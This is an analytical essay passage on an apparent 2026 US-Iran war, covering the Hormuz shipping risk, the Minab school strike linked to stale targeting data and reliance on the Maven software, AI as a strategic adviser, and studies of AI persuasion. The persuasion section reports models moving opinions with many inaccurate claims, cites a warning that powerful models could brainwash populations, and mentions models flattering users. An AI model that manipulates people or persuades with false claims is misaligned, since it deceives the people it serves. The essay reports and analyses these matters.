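The strait carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day before the war. Iran can close it just by making shipowners afraid. If a tanker and its cargo were worth $250 million and had a 2% chance of being destroyed on each voyage, the expected loss would be $5 million per voyage. If air strikes destroyed nine-tenths of Iran's launchers and the risk fell in proportion, the expected loss would still be $500,000, and the crew might refuse to sail. Just Security also argues that the existence of the threat deters shipping as much as its size does.

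Bombing also used up leverage, because a government gives way to avoid damage still to come, and each valuable target destroyed leaves less to threaten. According to Just Security, killing Khamenei on the first night used up the greatest threat before bargaining began and convinced his successors that the regime's survival was at stake. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites sources who said that by July, Cooper was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list.

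Weapons stocks were also shrinking. Just Security reports concern over munitions and the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles, both of which take a long time to replace. By press estimates, the United States fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors in the twelve-day war of June 2025, about a quarter of its stock, when factories were delivering roughly a dozen a year. Choosing targets faster brings on such a shortage sooner.

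On 17 June, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium. The United States would waive sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) calls a major concession. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after Iranian attacks on shipping. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reports that two large diplomatic efforts had produced no lasting agreement by August.

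In early December, talks were stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though far fewer than in March (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)). Iran's top security official called its seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. The American navy was blockading Iranian ports, and CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that the navy said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships carrying 2 billion barrels of oil out of the Gulf in recent months. That is about a hundred days of pre-war traffic, so the strait is far from fully closed. President Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and makes a deal unnecessary. He may yet prove right about the pressure, but a war that was promised to last weeks is in its tenth month, and he has acknowledged that the war probably contributed to his party's defeat in the November elections.

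### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 deaths, including 120 children, while Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

The site had once belonged to a naval base. In a July letter, twenty-five senators summarised reports on the Pentagon's investigation (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). According to those reports, an analyst noticed as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but recorded this in a system not connected to the targeting database. Later reviewers didn't correct the database either. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software had repeatedly warned that its intelligence was old, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before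 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)).

Accounts differ on how much AI was to blame. In March, officials told The New York Times that the mistake probably came from ordinary human error rather than new technology. By September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators blamed over-reliance on AI as well as poor intelligence and old images. According to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed those reports, some of Cooper's staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

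These accounts can fit together. People had failed to keep the record up to date, and some of them trusted a machine to catch what they had missed. Speed made the consequences worse. If one target record in a thousand is dangerously out of date, a force that strikes 1,000 targets on the first day will probably act on an outdated record before anyone can learn from the mistake. A staff that strikes 100 a day has the same error rate but, on average, ten days to find the first outdated record and check the rest.

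More precise bombing may still spare civilians if someone builds in safeguards. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early use of Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for features that would prevent such harm.

### Whether AI failed at strategy in Iran

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, argues that AI was no good at strategy in that war because language models lack a sound model of the world, do badly in situations unlike their training data, and flatter their users. The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames an older mistake, relying on bombing to win. He says that bombing an enemy's homeland has seldom won a war by itself, in Korea, Vietnam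 or elsewhere, and that Air Force generals hoped AI would change this. He thinks AI helps more with supply, maintenance and direct support for troops.

Arquilla's claim is better supported. The planners got the speed they wanted, but Iran did not give in. Just Security notes that the first strikes came faster than Iran could respond, but no follow-up operation was ready to exploit the confusion, and the advantage soon faded.

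Marcus only presumes that someone asked AI for strategic advice, and his claim needs evidence that they did. Arquilla writes that senior American officials have used AI on national strategy and crisis decisions for years, so someone may have done so in this war. But the published accounts of the war describe AI being used for targets, weapons and warnings. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems don't address whether more strikes lead to victory.

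A comment below Marcus's essay describes someone asking the Chinese model DeepSeek, just before the war, whether the United States could replace Iran's regime with one it would find tolerable. DeepSeek put the odds at basically zero. This suggests that the AI systems of early 2026 could make a sceptical forecast, but a single anecdote is weak evidence, and a more hopefully phrased question might have got a more hopeful answer.

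Good human advice was available too. American military leaders foresaw that Iran might close the strait, according to Just Security, but the politicians rejected the premise. The politicians also heard opposing advice from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who pressed for a joint strike on Iran's leaders and supplied intelligence to support it. A superhuman adviser would have had to compete with other advisers and convince the politicians, just as the human ones did.

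Whether an AI adviser would have opposed the war depends on what the president wanted and on the forecast chance of a long closure of Hormuz, a risk the politicians dismissed. Suppose, with invented values, that crippling Iran's forces is worth 10 points, a friendlier regime 50, and a long closure −60. Suppose also that the war is certain to cripple Iran's forces and has a 10% chance of bringing a friendlier regime. If the chance of a long closure is 10%, the war is worth 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 points, and the adviser should recommend it. If the chance is 50%, the war is worth 10 + 5 − 30 = −15 points, and the adviser should oppose it.

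A good adviser might also have found a better answer than yes or no. It could have advised assembling escorts and minesweepers before the first strike, or leaving Khamenei alive so that someone had the authority to concede. It could also have suggested declaring success after forty days, as Bismarck stopped short of Vienna in 1866, though ending the bombing would not have obliged Iran to let tankers through. Austria had wanted peace, whereas Iran had learned that blocking the strait worked better than firing missiles.

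One war is weak evidence about AI. If AI support had doubled the chance of political success from 20% to 40%, the chance of failure would still have been 60%, down from 80%. Someone who began with a 50% probability that AI helps this much would lower it only to about 43% after seeing one failure. The war does show that an enormous gain in the speed of operations can leave the political outcome unsettled, even against a much weaker enemy. It provides little evidence about a far better mind that advises on whether to fight at all.

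### Why force often fails to win consent

A bomb can destroy a missile without anyone's cooperation, but a government needs people to pay taxes, obey courts and report threats. The United States had overwhelming force in Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to impose its preferred form of government on either country. Weisiger argues that a lack of military capacity did not cause this failure.

American and Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power in about two months in 2001. The United States had around 100,000 troops in the country by 2011 and spent more than $80 billion on Afghan security forces over two decades. The Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021, within days of reaching the largest cities.

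A villager's choice explains part of this. Suppose that informing on the Taliban earns a reward worth b if they never come back, and costs the villager c if they do. If q is the chance that they return, informing pays only when:

(1 − q)b > qc

If revenge would be twenty times as bad as the reward is good, the villager should stay silent unless the chance of the Taliban returning is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. Killing local fighters lowers that chance for a few months. But everyone knew that the Americans would eventually leave and the Taliban would stay, and no adviser could change that. An adviser could have helped more by telling the president early that the war needed either a commitment of several decades or a deal with the Taliban while they were weak.

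In Iraq, bad decisions mattered more. In 2003, American troops reached central Baghdad in three weeks. In May, the American administrator, Paul Bremer, dissolved the Iraqi army, which put several hundred thousand men with military training out of work. Some of them joined the insurgency that grew over the following months. Before the invasion, analysts at the US Army War College had warned against dissolving the army. The Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, had told Congress that an occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, but the deputy defence secretary publicly dismissed the figure. Leaders could therefore have avoided some of the worst mistakes by listening to the human advice they had. Even then, Iraq's Shia, Sunni and Kurdish parties would have disagreed about who should rule.

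Force sometimes leads to a durable settlement. After 1945, West Germany and Japan became stable democracies and American allies. Both had surrendered completely, both had experienced civil servants and some history of elections, and fear of the Soviet Union gave them a reason to want American troops nearby. A superhuman adviser could help a government judge, before it invades, whether such conditions exist, and that may be more useful than any plan for the occupation.

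### Persuasion as a way round

An adviser that could change what people want might not need force. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that much more powerful models could probably brainwash many people, perhaps most, into any ideology a government chose, if the models were part of people's daily lives and influenced them over months or years. Weisiger replies that no message, however perfect, would make policymakers, soldiers or citizens act against their core interests.

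Experiments published in 2025 found that AI can change opinions, though by much less than Amodei expects of future systems. In the largest, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The most persuasive setup moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. It worked mainly by making many factual claims, around 30% of which were inaccurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. About two-fifths of the effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

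Voters' preferences between candidates shifted less, at least in the United States. Before the 2024 presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues had a chatbot argue for Kamala Harris. It moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. A chatbot arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

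Models can also be more persuasive than people. When Francesco Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 basic personal details about its opponent in a short online debate, it outperformed a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 is long obsolete, so newer models may well have widened the lead.

The volunteers in these studies had agreed to talk to a chatbot for several minutes, which most people in a real campaign won't do. If a conversation moves each participant by 16 points, two-fifths of that shift lasts, and one adult in twenty takes part, average opinion shifts by about 0.3 points. That could decide a very close election but would not reconcile a country to occupation. A government that controlled the assistant everybody used every day could reach nearly 100% of people instead of 5%, and the conversations would continue indefinitely. Nobody has measured what years of this would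 do. Amodei's fear is therefore most plausible for a state that controls its own citizens' information, and much less plausible for one trying to win over a foreign population.

Weisiger points out that a foreign power faces a further difficulty, because people who suspect that an enemy's AI wrote a message may resist it more strongly. They may also start to doubt honest messages that happen to suit the enemy. Stalin similarly doubted true warnings of a German invasion because he thought they served Britain.

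Persuasion also works best when it fits what the listener already wants. Bismarck could appeal to Napoleon III's existing interests in 1866, because the emperor already hoped to profit from a long war between his neighbours. In Afghanistan, the Taliban left "night letters" at people's doors, ordering them to stop working for the government or die. The letters were often crude, but the threats were credible because readers knew the writers lived nearby.
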